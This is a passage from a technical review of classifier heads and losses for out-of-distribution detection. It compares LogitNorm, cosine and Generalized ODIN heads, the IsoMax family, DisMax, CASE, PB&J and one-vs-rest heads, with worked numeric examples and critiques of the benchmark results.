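Spratling and Schütt trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet-1K, with three architectures for each. The smallest had about 20,000 parameters and the largest, a vision transformer, about 87 million. They usually repeated the training five times, though only once for the largest network. For each dataset, they measured how well the MSP separated the test images from seven sets of unknown images, and averaged the seven AUROCs.

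HEM rejected unknown images better than cross-entropy in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and architecture. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was about one percentage point lower on average. The plain hinge loss did no better than cross-entropy at rejecting unknown images and usually classified less accurately. The benefit therefore depends on how the loss combines the errors as well as on the margin. HEM also rejected unknown images better than cross-entropy when some classes had 10 or 100 times as many training images as others.

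The test sets mostly measure far-OOD detection. Four of the seven are synthetic: random blobs, random pixels, test images with shuffled pixels, and test images with randomised spatial-frequency phases. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the other three are textures, house numbers and CIFAR-100, and only CIFAR-100 is near-OOD. The average score over the seven sets can therefore rise considerably even if detection of unfamiliar objects does not improve.

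The comparison favors each loss in some ways. The learning rates and schedules came from work with cross-entropy, which probably puts HEM at a disadvantage. Halving the initial learning rate for one CIFAR-10 network raised HEM's accuracy from 94.73% to 95.32% and its AUROC from 96.16 to 96.56. But the researchers chose HEM's margin after preliminary tests that included detecting unknown images, while cross-entropy had no comparable setting to tune. They ran those tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a pairing the main study left out, though it used each of the two in other pairings. All of these results come from the group that proposed the loss.

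The margin also affects which detection score works. HEM sets it to $\sqrt{2000/N}$, where $N$ is the number of training images, which gives 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and about 0.04 for ImageNet. If the correct logit exceeds nine other, equal logits by exactly 0.2, its softmax probability is only 0.12, so confidence can still vary widely. A large margin requires large logits, which push the top probability toward one for familiar and unfamiliar images alike. In the preliminary tests, large margins hurt detection with the MSP, but the maximum logit still worked. HEM's good results with the MSP therefore depend on a small margin as well as on the form of the loss.

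### LogitNorm: direction or early stopping

LogitNorm also keeps the linear head. Wei and colleagues, who proposed it in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, divide the logit vector $z$ by its length before computing cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{LN}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\|z\|)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/(\tau\|z\|)}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ is 0.04 for CIFAR-10. Doubling every logit doesn't change the loss, so the network can reduce the loss only by changing the direction of $z$. After training, the detector uses the logits without dividing them by their length.

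On a CIFAR-10 network, LogitNorm reduced the FPR95 of the MSP from 49.52% to 15.65%, averaged over six OOD sets, and raised AUROC from 91.55 to 96.91. Accuracy barely changed (94.75% before, 94.69% after). On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 fell from 79.82% to 58.49%, but the improvement varied widely between OOD sets. FPR95 fell from 67.94% to 13.93% on crops of LSUN scenes, but only from 81.09% to 80.20% on Places365.

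The loss also changed which score was best. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with cross-entropy, energy had an FPR95 of 26.82%, far better than the MSP. With LogitNorm, energy improved to 19.14% but fell behind the MSP. A comparison of scoring rules on one network may therefore not carry over to networks trained differently.

The head's outputs need to be calibrated before they can be used as probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 3.20% to 66.95% because the network's confidence was far too low. Fitting a single temperature to separate validation data reduced the gap to 0.41%, slightly better than the 0.66% that cross-entropy reached with the same correction.

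Wei and colleagues attribute LogitNorm's success to the normalisation, which removes the incentive to lengthen the logit vector because doing so no longer reduces the loss. Spratling and Schütt think that the small value of $\tau$ matters more, because it makes LogitNorm behave like a margin loss. Suppose there are ten classes and the correct logit leads nine equal rivals by a quarter of the vector's length. With $\tau = 1$ the loss is 2.08, and the example still strongly affects training. With $\tau = 0.04$ the loss is 0.017, so the example has little further effect. In effect, LogitNorm imposes a margin that grows in proportion to the logits.

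HEM supports the margin explanation, since it detects unknown images about as well without normalising anything. Spratling and Schütt also tried values of $\tau$ between 0.01 and 1, always with normalisation, and found that 0.04 worked best for detection. That test doesn't settle the matter, because a large $\tau$ also limits how low the loss can go. Wei and colleagues show that with ten classes and $\tau = 1$, the loss can never fall below about 0.80, however good the predictions, which may make training harder. Normalisation is clearly useful too. Without it, cross-entropy with an equally small constant failed to train, possibly because badly wrong predictions early in training produce enormous losses.

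A further experiment rules out a simpler explanation, that short logit vectors are enough. Wei and colleagues added a penalty on logit length to ordinary cross-entropy and compared the average lengths for CIFAR-10 test images and SVHN house numbers:

| Loss | Length, CIFAR-10 | Length, SVHN | FPR95 over six OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 49.52% |
| Cross-entropy with length penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 57.62% |
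| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 15.65% |

The penalty shortened the logits of familiar and unfamiliar images by similar proportions and made detection worse. With LogitNorm, familiar images have logits three times as long as unfamiliar ones. Although the training loss ignores length, length becomes a strong signal of familiarity in the trained network, and the MSP benefits because shorter logits give lower confidence.

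### Cosine heads

A cosine head removes length from the logits themselves, during training and in use. It compares only the directions of the feature vector and the class weights:

$$z_k = s\cos\theta_k, \qquad \cos\theta_k = \frac{w_k \cdot h}{\|w_k\|\,\|h\|}.$$

The scale $s$ is necessary because a cosine never exceeds 1. If the correct class has a cosine of 1 and nine others have 0, softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.23 without a scale and almost 1 with a scale of 16.

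Researchers developed several heads of this kind for face recognition, where a system must compare people who were not in its training data. ArcFace and CosFace add a margin during training. CosFace replaces the correct class's cosine with $\cos\theta_y - m$, and ArcFace replaces it with $\cos(\theta_y + m)$. Suppose the features make an angle of 40 degrees with the correct class and 60 degrees with a rival. The cosines are 0.77 and 0.50, so the prediction is right. A CosFace margin of 0.3 lowers the correct class's value to 0.47, and an ArcFace margin of 25 degrees lowers it to 0.42. Both are below the rival's 0.50, so training treats the example as wrong and keeps pulling its features towards the correct class.

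The loss with these margins is still cross-entropy, so it never reaches exactly zero, whereas a hinge loss reaches zero once every example clears the margin, which lets training stop. Adding a margin to cross-entropy makes the task harder, which draws each class together and moves the classes apart.

Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, adapted the cosine head to OOD detection without a margin. Their network predicts the scale separately for each input,

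$$s = \exp\{\text{BN}(w_s \cdot h + b_s)\},$$

where BN is batch normalisation, which brings values to a standard mean and spread. The OOD score is the negative of the largest cosine and leaves out $s$. Since it has no settings to tune, the method needs no sample of OOD images in advance.

Their ablation shows how much detection performance depends on details other than the cosine. The figures are AUROCs for detecting resized Tiny ImageNet images with a wide residual network.

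| Head | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax head, MSP | 89.22 | 76.59 |
| Standard logits times a predicted scale | 95.74 | 88.70 |
| Cosine, fixed scale of 32 | 96.53 | 89.02 |
| Cosine, fixed scale of 128 | 62.02 | 94.82 |
| Cosine, predicted scale | 95.16 | 91.30 |
| Cosine, predicted scale, no weight decay on the head | 97.66 | 95.84 |

Adding a predicted scale to a standard head brought most of the improvement, which surprised Techapanurak and colleagues. Replacing the standard logits with cosines then made results slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and somewhat better on CIFAR-100. Finally, exempting the head from weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, added 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 on CIFAR-100. They did not try this with the standard head, so it is uncertain how much of the final result needs a cosine. A fixed scale can also work,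 but a value of 128, which is nearly the best for CIFAR-100, works very badly for CIFAR-10.

The cosine head reduced accuracy, particularly with many classes. The wide network's accuracy fell from 81.04% to 78.53% on CIFAR-100 and from 95.99% to 95.72% on CIFAR-10. Techapanurak and colleagues suggest running a cosine network for detection alongside a standard one for classification, which avoids this loss but requires two networks.

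They also noticed that the Tiny ImageNet and LSUN crops used in many papers, including Liang and colleagues' ODIN paper, have a black frame two pixels wide. On a CIFAR-100 network, removing the frame from the Tiny ImageNet crops lowered ODIN's AUROC from 94.48 to 88.54, so part of its apparent success there came from the frame rather than the content of the pictures. The cosine head's AUROC fell only from 97.90 to 97.31.

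### Two factors in one logit

Hsu, Shen and colleagues, in *Generalized ODIN*, reached nearly the same head at about the same time, starting from probability. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a class on the assumption that the input is in-distribution. By the rule for conditional probability,

$$p(y \mid \text{ID}, x) = \frac{p(y, \text{ID} \mid x)}{p(\text{ID} \mid x)}.$$

Suppose an unfamiliar image has a 10% chance of being in-distribution (ID) and a 9% chance of being both ID and a cat. Dividing 0.09 by 0.1 gives a confidence of 90% in "cat". Both small probabilities would have been useful warnings, but neither can be recovered from the 90% alone.

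Their head follows this division by computing each logit as $z_k = u_k/g$. The denominator $g$, which all classes share, is a number between 0 and 1 that a small extra layer computes from the features. The numerator $u_k$ can be an ordinary linear score, a negative squared distance to a class centre or a cosine. After training, either the largest $u_k$ or $g$ itself can be used as a detection score, with low values indicating an unfamiliar input. The cosine version is almost identical to the scaled cosine head, with $1/g$ in place of $s$.

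Training does not require $g$ to become the probability that an input is ID, because the loss depends only on the ratio and the training data contains no OOD examples. Hsu and colleagues argue that the structure encourages the split but acknowledge that it does not guarantee it. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks, both parts of the ratio detected OOD images better than the corresponding heads without the division. On CIFAR-100, $g$ and the linear version of $u_k$ failed. Both recovered when training randomly switched off 70% of the features at a time, which suggests overfitting, but this made the distance and cosine versions worse.

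The full method also nudges each image's pixels, as ODIN does, but chooses the size of the nudge using only ID images. On a CIFAR-100 network it reached an AUROC of 95.9 against SVHN, compared with 78.1 for the MSP. Techapanurak and colleagues obtained 96.9 with the same architecture and no nudging. The similar results from two groups are good evidence that the gain on this kind of test is real. In a later comparison on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues found an average FPR95 of 25.24% for Generalized ODIN and 15.65% for LogitNorm, their own method.

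A larger experiment separates new classes from new styles. DomainNet contains pictures of 345 kinds of object in several styles. Hsu and colleagues trained on photographs of half the classes and treated everything else as OOD. These are the AUROCs, with ODIN in a version that needs no OOD images for tuning:

| Unfamiliar images | MSP | ODIN | Cosine version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new classes | 75.1 | 69.9 | 69.8 |
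| Sketches, same classes | 75.5 | 80.7 | 84.5 |
| Sketches, new classes | 81.8 | 85.7 | 89.1 |
| Simple drawings, same classes | 78.8 | 96.4 | 96.9 |
| Simple drawings, new classes | 80.5 | 96.9 | 97.4 |

The cosine version detects a change of style very well, but it does worse than plain softmax confidence when the style stays the same and only the classes are new. ODIN's performance drops by nearly the same amount, and both methods perturb the input pixels, so the perturbation may be more responsible for the drop than the cosine. Simple drawings of familiar classes also score almost as high as drawings of new ones. A benchmark that requires the detector to accept familiar objects in a new style, such as OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting, would count most detections of those familiar classes as false alarms.

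### What feature length adds

If a feature vector shrinks from length 10 to length 1 without changing direction, the MSP of a linear head drops, but every cosine stays the same. Pearce and colleagues describe two signs that an input is unfamiliar, a shorter feature vector and an unusual direction, and a cosine score can therefore use only the direction.

Ignoring feature length keeps the cosine score from growing without limit as an input is scaled up, since a cosine stays between −1 and 1. The features of a ReLU network eventually grow in a straight line, so their direction converges and each cosine approaches a fixed value. That value could still be high, so distant inputs do not necessarily look unfamiliar.

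The length of the feature vector can still affect a cosine head through the scale. Both $s$ and $g$ are computed from the full feature vector, so a shorter vector can change them even when no cosine changes. The usual detection score leaves them out. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, $g$ was less reliable than the cosine on CIFAR-100, which is one reason to omit it. By contrast, LogitNorm removes the length of the logits in training but keeps it in the score. The threefold difference in length between CIFAR-10 and SVHN images shows that length can be informative when training does not reward it directly.

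### Tightly separated classes

Margin and cosine losses are often designed to make each class compact and keep it far from the others. This may leave more empty space for unfamiliar inputs, but it can also teach the extractor to discard detail that would help detect them. If training pulls every picture of a dog towards the same point, the features can lose what distinguishes one dog from another. A wolf might differ from the training dogs mainly in those details, in which case its features would fall among theirs.

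Some of the evidence that this happens is indirect, because it concerns transferring features to new tasks rather than detecting unknown inputs. Kornblith and colleagues (2021) found that several losses, including logit normalisation and cosine softmax, improved accuracy on ImageNet but produced features that worked less well for other tasks.

Techapanurak and colleagues made two-dimensional maps of the features of two CIFAR-100 networks, one with a standard head and one with a cosine head. In the standard network, each familiar class formed a compact cluster, but many out-of-distribution images from Tiny ImageNet and LSUN fell inside the clusters. In the cosine network, the classes were more spread out and overlapped less with the unfamiliar images. The standard network was the worse detector, even though its classes looked tighter. The maps suggest that a cosine head doesn't necessarily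 produce tighter classes than a standard one, at least without an added margin. This evidence is weak, however, because the maps were made with t-SNE, which preserves which points are neighbours but can distort distances and cluster sizes.

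## Heads that measure distance to class centres

A cosine head compares directions, whereas a *prototype head* compares positions. Each class $k$ has a *centre* (or prototype) $c_k$, which is a point in feature space, and the class's logit is the negative distance from the feature vector to that point, multiplied by a scale $s$:

$$z_k = -s\,d(h, c_k).$$

The predicted class is the one with the nearest centre. Training minimises

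$$L = -\log\frac{e^{-s\,d(h,c_y)}}{\sum_k e^{-s\,d(h,c_k)}} + \lambda\|h - c_y\|^2,$$

where $y$ is the correct class. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, computed from distances. The second term is optional and pulls each training example towards its own centre. In most of these heads the centres are parameters that training adjusts together with the rest of the network, though some methods fix them in advance or use class averages.

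Heads that measure distance to class centres seem well suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs, because an input far from every centre is unlike every class. But their softmax probabilities don't necessarily reflect how far the input is from the centres.

### Squared distance gives back a linear head

With squared Euclidean distance, each logit expands to

$$-s\|h - c_k\|^2 = -s\|h\|^2 + 2s\,c_k\cdot h - s\|c_k\|^2.$$

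The term $-s\|h\|^2$ is the same for every class, so it cancels inside softmax and leaves a linear logit with weights $w_k = 2s\,c_k$ and offset $b_k = -s\|c_k\|^2$. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017), which used class averages as centres, gives this derivation for a scale of 1. It still reports that squared distance works well, and suggests that the layers below the head can learn any non-linearity the task needs.

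That may be enough for classification, but it doesn't help with far-away inputs, because Hein and colleagues' theorem on growing confidence applies to this head as it does to any linear one. The term in $\|h\|^2$ cancels only because the classes share a scale. If each class had its own scale, the term would differ between classes and would not cancel.

Unsquared distance behaves differently. By the triangle inequality, the distances from any point to two centres can't differ by more than the distance between the centres:

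$$|d(h,c_j) - d(h,c_k)| \leq \|c_j - c_k\|.$$

The gap between two logits is therefore at most $s\|c_j - c_k\|$, however far the input is from the centres. For example, if two classes have centres at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the scale is 1, the gap is at most 2.

| Feature vector | Top probability, squared | Top probability, unsquared | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), on a centre | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0 |
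| (0, 0), halfway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0.9997 | 0.881 | 1 |
| (100, 0) | 1 − e⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 0.881 | 99 |

At (100, 0) the squared distances are 10,201 and 9,801, and their gap of 400 gives a probability of practically 1. The unsquared distances are 101 and 99, and their gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.881, the same as for a point exactly on a class centre. Only the smallest distance, 99, shows that the input is far from both classes.

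### The smallest distance as a detection score

Scoring an input by its smallest distance is equivalent to using the maximum logit score, since the largest logit is $-s$ times the smallest distance. This score depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The squared-distance head above and its equivalent linear head give the same probabilities for every input, and so have the same cross-entropy loss, but their largest logits can differ greatly. At (100, 0), the largest logit is 199 in the linear head, which would indicate a very familiar input, and −9,801 in the squared-distance head, which would indicate a very unfamiliar one.

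This also means that cross-entropy alone doesn't make the smallest distance meaningful. If both centres in the example move up by 50, to (−1, 50) and (1, 50), the squared-distance head gives the same probabilities everywhere, but the familiar point (1, 0) is now 50 away from its centre. With ten classes and 512 features, there are at least 503 independent directions in which all the centres can move together without changing the probabilities. With unsquared distance, such a shift does change the probabilities, but a similar problem remains. The loss is the same at (1, 0) and (100, 0), so it doesn't favour placing a training example at its centre over placing it 99 away.

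The pull term penalises distance from the correct class centre. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it adds 98 to the loss at (100, 0) and nothing at (1, 0). Another remedy is to turn each distance into its own yes/no probability, as one-vs-rest heads do. These probabilities don't share a denominator, so an amount added to every distance no longer cancels.

### IsoMax

IsoMax is a prototype head that uses unsquared distance and has no pull term. It first appeared in the 2019 version of *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020) describe it more fully in the expanded paper of the same name. They rejected squared distance because it is equivalent to a linear model, made training less stable and, when training succeeded, led to worse detection of unfamiliar inputs.

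The scale is 10 during training, and the detector removes it afterwards. Suppose an image is at a distance of 1 from its own centre and 2 from nine others. With the scale, the top probability is 0.9996, so the training loss is nearly zero. Without it, the top probability is 0.23 and the entropy is 2.23, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. Removing the scale doesn't change the predicted labels. The OOD score is the entropy without the scale, which can vary between inputs because the probabilities are no longer all close to 0 or 1.

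Macêdo and colleagues compared three combinations of loss and score on the same architecture, a small DenseNet. These are the FPR95 values for four of the pairs they tested:

| Training data, OOD data | Softmax, MSP | Softmax, entropy | IsoMax, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 67.9% | 66.9% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 35.2% | 30.4% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 79.5% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
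| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 81.3% | 75.7% | 36.9% |

The middle column shows that switching from MSP to entropy on the softmax network changed little, so most of the improvement came from training with IsoMax. The third row is an exception at this threshold, though AUROC for that pair rose from 81.8 to 88.8. IsoMax also helped on text, although that comparison changed the score as well as the loss. For a recurrent network trained on 20 Newsgroups, AUROC rose from 85.4 to 90.0 against film reviews and from 80.9 to 82.7 against image captions.

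Both the distance and the scale improved detection. On SVHN, IsoMax with a scale of 1 already detected unfamiliar images better than softmax. Scales of 3 and 10 improved detection further, but larger values did not add to the gain. Training with a scale of 10 and then removing it worked better than training with a scale of 1 and then changing the temperature. The scale therefore helps partly by changing what the whole network learns.

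Adding a pull term to IsoMax gave mixed results. FPR95, averaged over the OOD sets, fell from 58.2% to 51.8% for a ResNet on CIFAR-100 but rose from 7.6% to 17.8% for the same architecture on SVHN, even though Macêdo and colleagues chose the term's weight using OOD data. All of these tests used entropy as the score, so they don't show whether the pull term would have improved detection with the smallest distance as the score, where it is most needed.

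### IsoMax+

Macêdo and Ludermir (2021), in *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss*, scale every feature vector and every centre to length 1 before measuring the distance. They also multiply the distances by a single learned number, because two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. The OOD score is the smallest distance, which requires no extra computation because the head has already computed it to choose a class.

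They tested both heads with both scores. The figures are FPR95, averaged over SVHN and resized images from Tiny ImageNet and LSUN.

| Network, training data | IsoMax, entropy | IsoMax, smallest distance | IsoMax+, entropy | IsoMax+, smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 15.8% | 99.1% | 10.7% | 5.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 93.8% | 36.3% | 19.4% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 28.4% | 99.9% | 25.2% | 17.2% |
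| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.9% | 98.4% | 77.7% | 56.1% |

With plain IsoMax, the smallest distance is almost useless as a score, as one would expect if the loss allows features to lie far from their centres. With IsoMax+, it is the better score in every row. For the DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the new distance and the new score each account for about half of the improvement from 53.5% to 19.4%. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, nearly all of the improvement comes from the new score, but that score only works because of the new distance. Accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of the softmax network's or slightly above it.

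Normalising the features also discards their length. In the two-centre example, (100, 0) becomes (1, 0) and lands exactly on its centre, so its smallest distance is zero and it can no longer be detected as an outlier. Macêdo and Ludermir regard this as a correction, because in plain IsoMax a short feature vector tends to raise the entropy, and they see no justification for treating such inputs as unfamiliar. But Pearce and colleagues found that unfamiliar images often do have shorter feature vectors, which suggests that IsoMax+ discards some useful information.

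For vectors of length 1, distance and angle are interchangeable:

$$\|\hat h - \hat c_k\| = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta_k},$$

where the hats mark normalised vectors. The smallest distance therefore ranks inputs in exactly the same order as the largest cosine, the score that Techapanurak and colleagues use. IsoMax+ differs from their cosine head only in how it trains the features. One difference is the pull near the centre. If the angle falls from 20 to 10 degrees, the distance halves, from 0.35 to 0.17, while $1 - \cos\theta$ falls to a quarter, from 0.060 to 0.015. A loss based on the unsquared distance thus keeps rewarding a closer fit when a cosine loss has almost stopped doing so. This may be why IsoMax+ works well without a predicted scale, although the comparison with a fixed-scale cosine head under identical training is missing.

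### DisMax

DisMax, which Macêdo, Zanchettin and Ludermir (2022) introduced in *Distinction Maximization Loss*, starts from IsoMax+ and adds the average distance to all $N$ centres to every logit:

$$z_j = -\Big(D_j + \frac{1}{N}\sum_n D_n\Big),$$

where $D_j$ is the scaled distance to centre $j$. The added term is the same for every class, so it cancels in softmax just as $\|h\|^2$ does. Macêdo and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the term still affects training through rounding in the computer's arithmetic, because the two losses gave different results in otherwise identical, repeatable runs. Rounding can make two runs diverge, but it gives no reason for one of them to come out better.

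The average has a clearer role in the OOD score, which is the largest logit plus the mean logit minus the entropy. A higher score means a more familiar input. In the paper's measurements, familiar images were on average closer than unfamiliar ones even to the centres of classes other than their own.

DisMax also trains the network on composite images, which make up half of each batch. Each combines patches from four other images, and the network is trained to assign a probability of one quarter to each of the four classes. The table gives FPR95 for networks trained on CIFAR-100, and the DisMax results are for training that includes the composite images.

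| Network | OOD data | Softmax | IsoMax+ | DisMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 (near) | 82.4% | 82.8% | 77.9% |
| DenseNet | Tiny ImageNet | 81.9% | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 80.6% | 82.0% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Tiny ImageNet | 79.4% | 56.7% | 14.6% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 (near) | 78.2% | 81.0% | 75.4% |
| Wide ResNet | Tiny ImageNet | 73.3% | 33.1% | 3.7% |

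DisMax detects Tiny ImageNet images almost perfectly but barely improves on softmax for CIFAR-10 photographs, where IsoMax+ is slightly worse than softmax. The DisMax column uses the top probability as the score for near-OOD tests and the composite score for far-OOD tests. Macêdo and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the kind of input isn't known in advance when a detector is in use.

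Some of the gain comes from the patched images rather than the distances. Training an ordinary softmax ResNet-34 on them lowered its FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet from 79.4% to 63.6%. The patches can also make detection worse, as they raised the share of SVHN images that the DisMax DenseNet wrongly accepted from 7.1% to 33.4%.

Results on larger images are more encouraging for near-OOD detection. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, replacing softmax with DisMax raised AUROC from 52.4 to 75.8 on ImageNet-O, a set of difficult images from other classes. Accuracy barely changed, from 69.9% to 69.6%, but FPR95 with DisMax was still 80.9%. The softmax AUROC is close to chance partly because ImageNet-O was built from images that a standard softmax classifier labelled with high confidence.

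### CASE: compact classes, separated centres

*CASE* (Feng, Jin and Wang, 2024) uses one loss to draw features towards their class centre and another to push the centres apart. The first, the compactness loss, is cross-entropy over squared distances between normalised vectors, divided by a number between 0 and 1 that a small layer predicts for each input.

Squaring the distance between unit vectors gives $2 - 2\cos\theta_k$, and the constant 2 cancels in softmax. The compactness loss is therefore cross-entropy over cosines with a scale predicted for each input, which is Hsu and colleagues' cosine head apart from a factor of two. The separability loss is new. It depends only on the centres, so it can't train a classifier by itself, and a network trained with it alone misclassified 99.06% of CIFAR-100 test images. Adding it to the compactness loss lowered the average FPR95 over nine OOD sets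 from 52.58% to 47.34% and the classification error from 26.22% to 25.44%. This moderate gain is probably due to the separability loss, since the rest of the set-up stayed the same.

Comparisons with other losses are harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues used the ODIN score for all of them:

| Training loss | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.53% | 77.18% |
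| LogitNorm | 50.75% | 81.83% |
| Generalized ODIN | 17.10% | 71.45% |
| IsoMax+ | 25.59% | 53.42% |
| CASE | 20.18% | 47.34% |

Generalized ODIN has the best result on CIFAR-10, ahead of CASE. On CIFAR-100 it is 19 points worse than the compactness loss alone, although the two heads are almost the same function. Differences in training or tuning probably explain much of that gap. Using the same score for every loss also doesn't treat them equally, because IsoMax+ was designed to use the smallest distance as its score and LogitNorm's main results use the MSP.

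The cross-entropy baseline also looks weak. Its ResNet-34 misclassified 30.45% of CIFAR-100 images, whereas the softmax ResNet-34 in the DisMax experiments misclassified 22.3%. Part of CASE's lead over cross-entropy may therefore come from a poorly trained baseline.

Feng and colleagues credit learned centres for CASE's advantage over CESED, an earlier method that fixes its centres at evenly spaced positions. Their ablation doesn't support this. Learned centres without the separability loss had an FPR95 of 52.58%, and CESED's fixed centres had 52.47%. (Another of their comparisons gives CESED 59.67% with the same score, so even this figure is uncertain.)

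### Inputs between the classes

A general complaint about distance methods is that they detect near-OOD inputs poorly. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) attributes this to unfamiliar inputs whose features lie close to the familiar classes and so get small distances.

The smallest distance can also miss an input that lies between two classes. In the two-centre example, (0, 0) and (2, 0) are both at a distance of 1 from the nearest centre, but their top probabilities, computed from unsquared distances, are 0.5 and 0.881. The top probability therefore distinguishes two points that the smallest distance does not, the reverse of what happens at (100, 0).

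*Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines class centres with a network that reconstructs the input image. For the distance part of its OOD score, the top probability, computed from the distances, worked better than the smallest distance. The paper suggests that this is because unfamiliar images often land between class regions and the classes may be spread unevenly around their centres. In IsoMax+, the smallest distance worked better, so the better score seems to depend on where a network places unfamiliar inputs.

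*Prototype Fusion* (2026) uses a small labelled sample to build class centres at several hidden layers of a trained classifier. The network stays frozen, so this is a post-hoc detector rather than a new head.

### Explaining a decision by its nearest example

A prototype head's decision is easier to explain than a linear head's, which is a sum over hundreds of feature values that mean little to a person. The prototype head chooses the class whose centre is closest to the input, and showing a training image near that centre illustrates the decision.

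Sit, Keith and Bergen (2024), in *Improving Explainability of Softmax Classifiers Using a Prototype-Based Joint Embedding Method*, take this further by using training images in place of learned centres. Their network, PB&J, draws one training image per class and measures the distance $d_i$ from the test image's features to those of each drawn image. It converts each distance into a similarity,

$$m_i = \log\frac{d_i^2 + 1}{d_i^2 + 10^{-10}},$$

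which is 23 at a distance of 0, 0.69 at 1 and 0.0001 at 100. A learned matrix of weights turns the similarities into logits. Far from every example all the similarities approach zero, so the probabilities become nearly equal, unlike those of the squared-distance head. Accuracy did not suffer much. On CIFAR-10 it was 95.0%, compared with 95.2% for a standard network.

Users can be shown the images that led to a prediction, and repeating the draw 100 times shows how often the network picks each label. Every draw produced the right label for an easy picture of an ankle boot, but for a difficult picture of a coat, the answers were split between "coat" and "shirt" and tended to follow whichever drawn example was closer. A user who saw only one draw would get a plausible explanation for whichever answer it produced. The split across draws is more informative than any single pair of images, but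 it measures how much the answer depends on the examples, which isn't necessarily the probability of being right.

A more basic problem is that every input has a nearest centre, even an input that belongs to no class. In the two-centre example, the nearest centre to (100, 0) is (1, 0), and showing the user that class's typical image would seem to support the prediction. The image explains why the head chose that class over the others. To judge whether the input belongs to any of them, the user also needs its distance from the centre and the usual range of distances for that class. If the head normalises its features, even an unfamiliar input's distance may fall within that range.

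A learned centre may also represent its class poorly. Training places it where it helps to separate the classes, and without a pull term the training images can lie far from it. In a squared-distance head, all the centres can shift together without changing any probability, so the training image nearest to a centre could change.

Even a real training example shows only that the network gave two images similar features, not what the images have in common. Two photographs of birds may be close because their plumage is similar or because both have a branch in the background. Sit and colleagues name the use of whole images as a limitation and propose matching parts of images in future work. ProtoPNet, an earlier model, already matches parts to classify bird species, with 79.2% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for PB&J.

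PB&J detects OOD inputs by their similarity to the nearest class average. When trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested with handwritten digits as the unfamiliar data, it had an AUROC of 95.1, compared with 84.3 for a standard network. With the datasets swapped, the figures were 99.2 and 98.4. These are easy, far-OOD tests on small greyscale images, and Sit and colleagues describe them as preliminary.

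## One-vs-rest, radial basis function and Gaussian process heads

A softmax head divides a total probability of one among its classes, so an amount added to every logit cancels. A *one-vs-rest* head (also called one-vs-all) has no shared total. It converts each logit into a separate yes/no probability with the sigmoid function:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_k}}.$$

Logits of −3, −4 and −5 have the same gaps as 2, 1 and 0, so softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.665 in both cases. The sigmoids are 0.047, 0.018 and 0.007 for the first set, and 0.881, 0.731 and 0.5 for the second. For the first input, every sigmoid is below a threshold of 0.5, while the top softmax probability is above it. The usual OOD score is one minus the largest sigmoid probability.

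The training loss adds up one yes/no cross-entropy per class:

$$L = -\log p_y - \sum_{k \neq y} \log(1 - p_k).$$

When the first of three classes is correct, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a one-vs-rest loss of 2.13, and logits of −3, −4 and −5 give 3.07. Softmax cross-entropy is 0.41 in both cases. The one-vs-rest loss is low only when the correct class's logit is positive and the others are negative, as with logits of 3, −4 and −5, which give 0.07.

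A one-vs-rest head doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar input gets a low probability for every class, because training teaches each classifier to reject only the other training classes. If the logits are linear, they also grow as the features move outward. Suppose three classes have weight vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane. Every direction in that plane is within 60 degrees of one of them, so a long enough feature vector in the plane always gets a high probability for at least one class.

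Support vector machines often separate each class from the rest, as Tang's networks did. In 2017, Shu, Xu and Liu introduced DOC (Deep Open Classification), a text classifier that was an early deep network with one-vs-rest outputs for open-set recognition.

### Linear or distance logits, softmax or one-vs-rest

Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty*, varied the logits and the output function independently. They combined linear and distance logits with softmax and one-vs-rest outputs, and trained the resulting four heads on identical architectures. The distance logit is the negative unsquared distance to a class centre, as in IsoMax but without the scale of 10. Since a negative number has a sigmoid below 0.5, the one-vs-rest version doubles it:

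$$p_k = \frac{2}{1 + e^{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the distance to centre $k$. This is 1 at the centre, 0.54 at a distance of 1 and 0.013 at a distance of 5. (The paper prints the distance with the opposite sign, which would give values above 1.)

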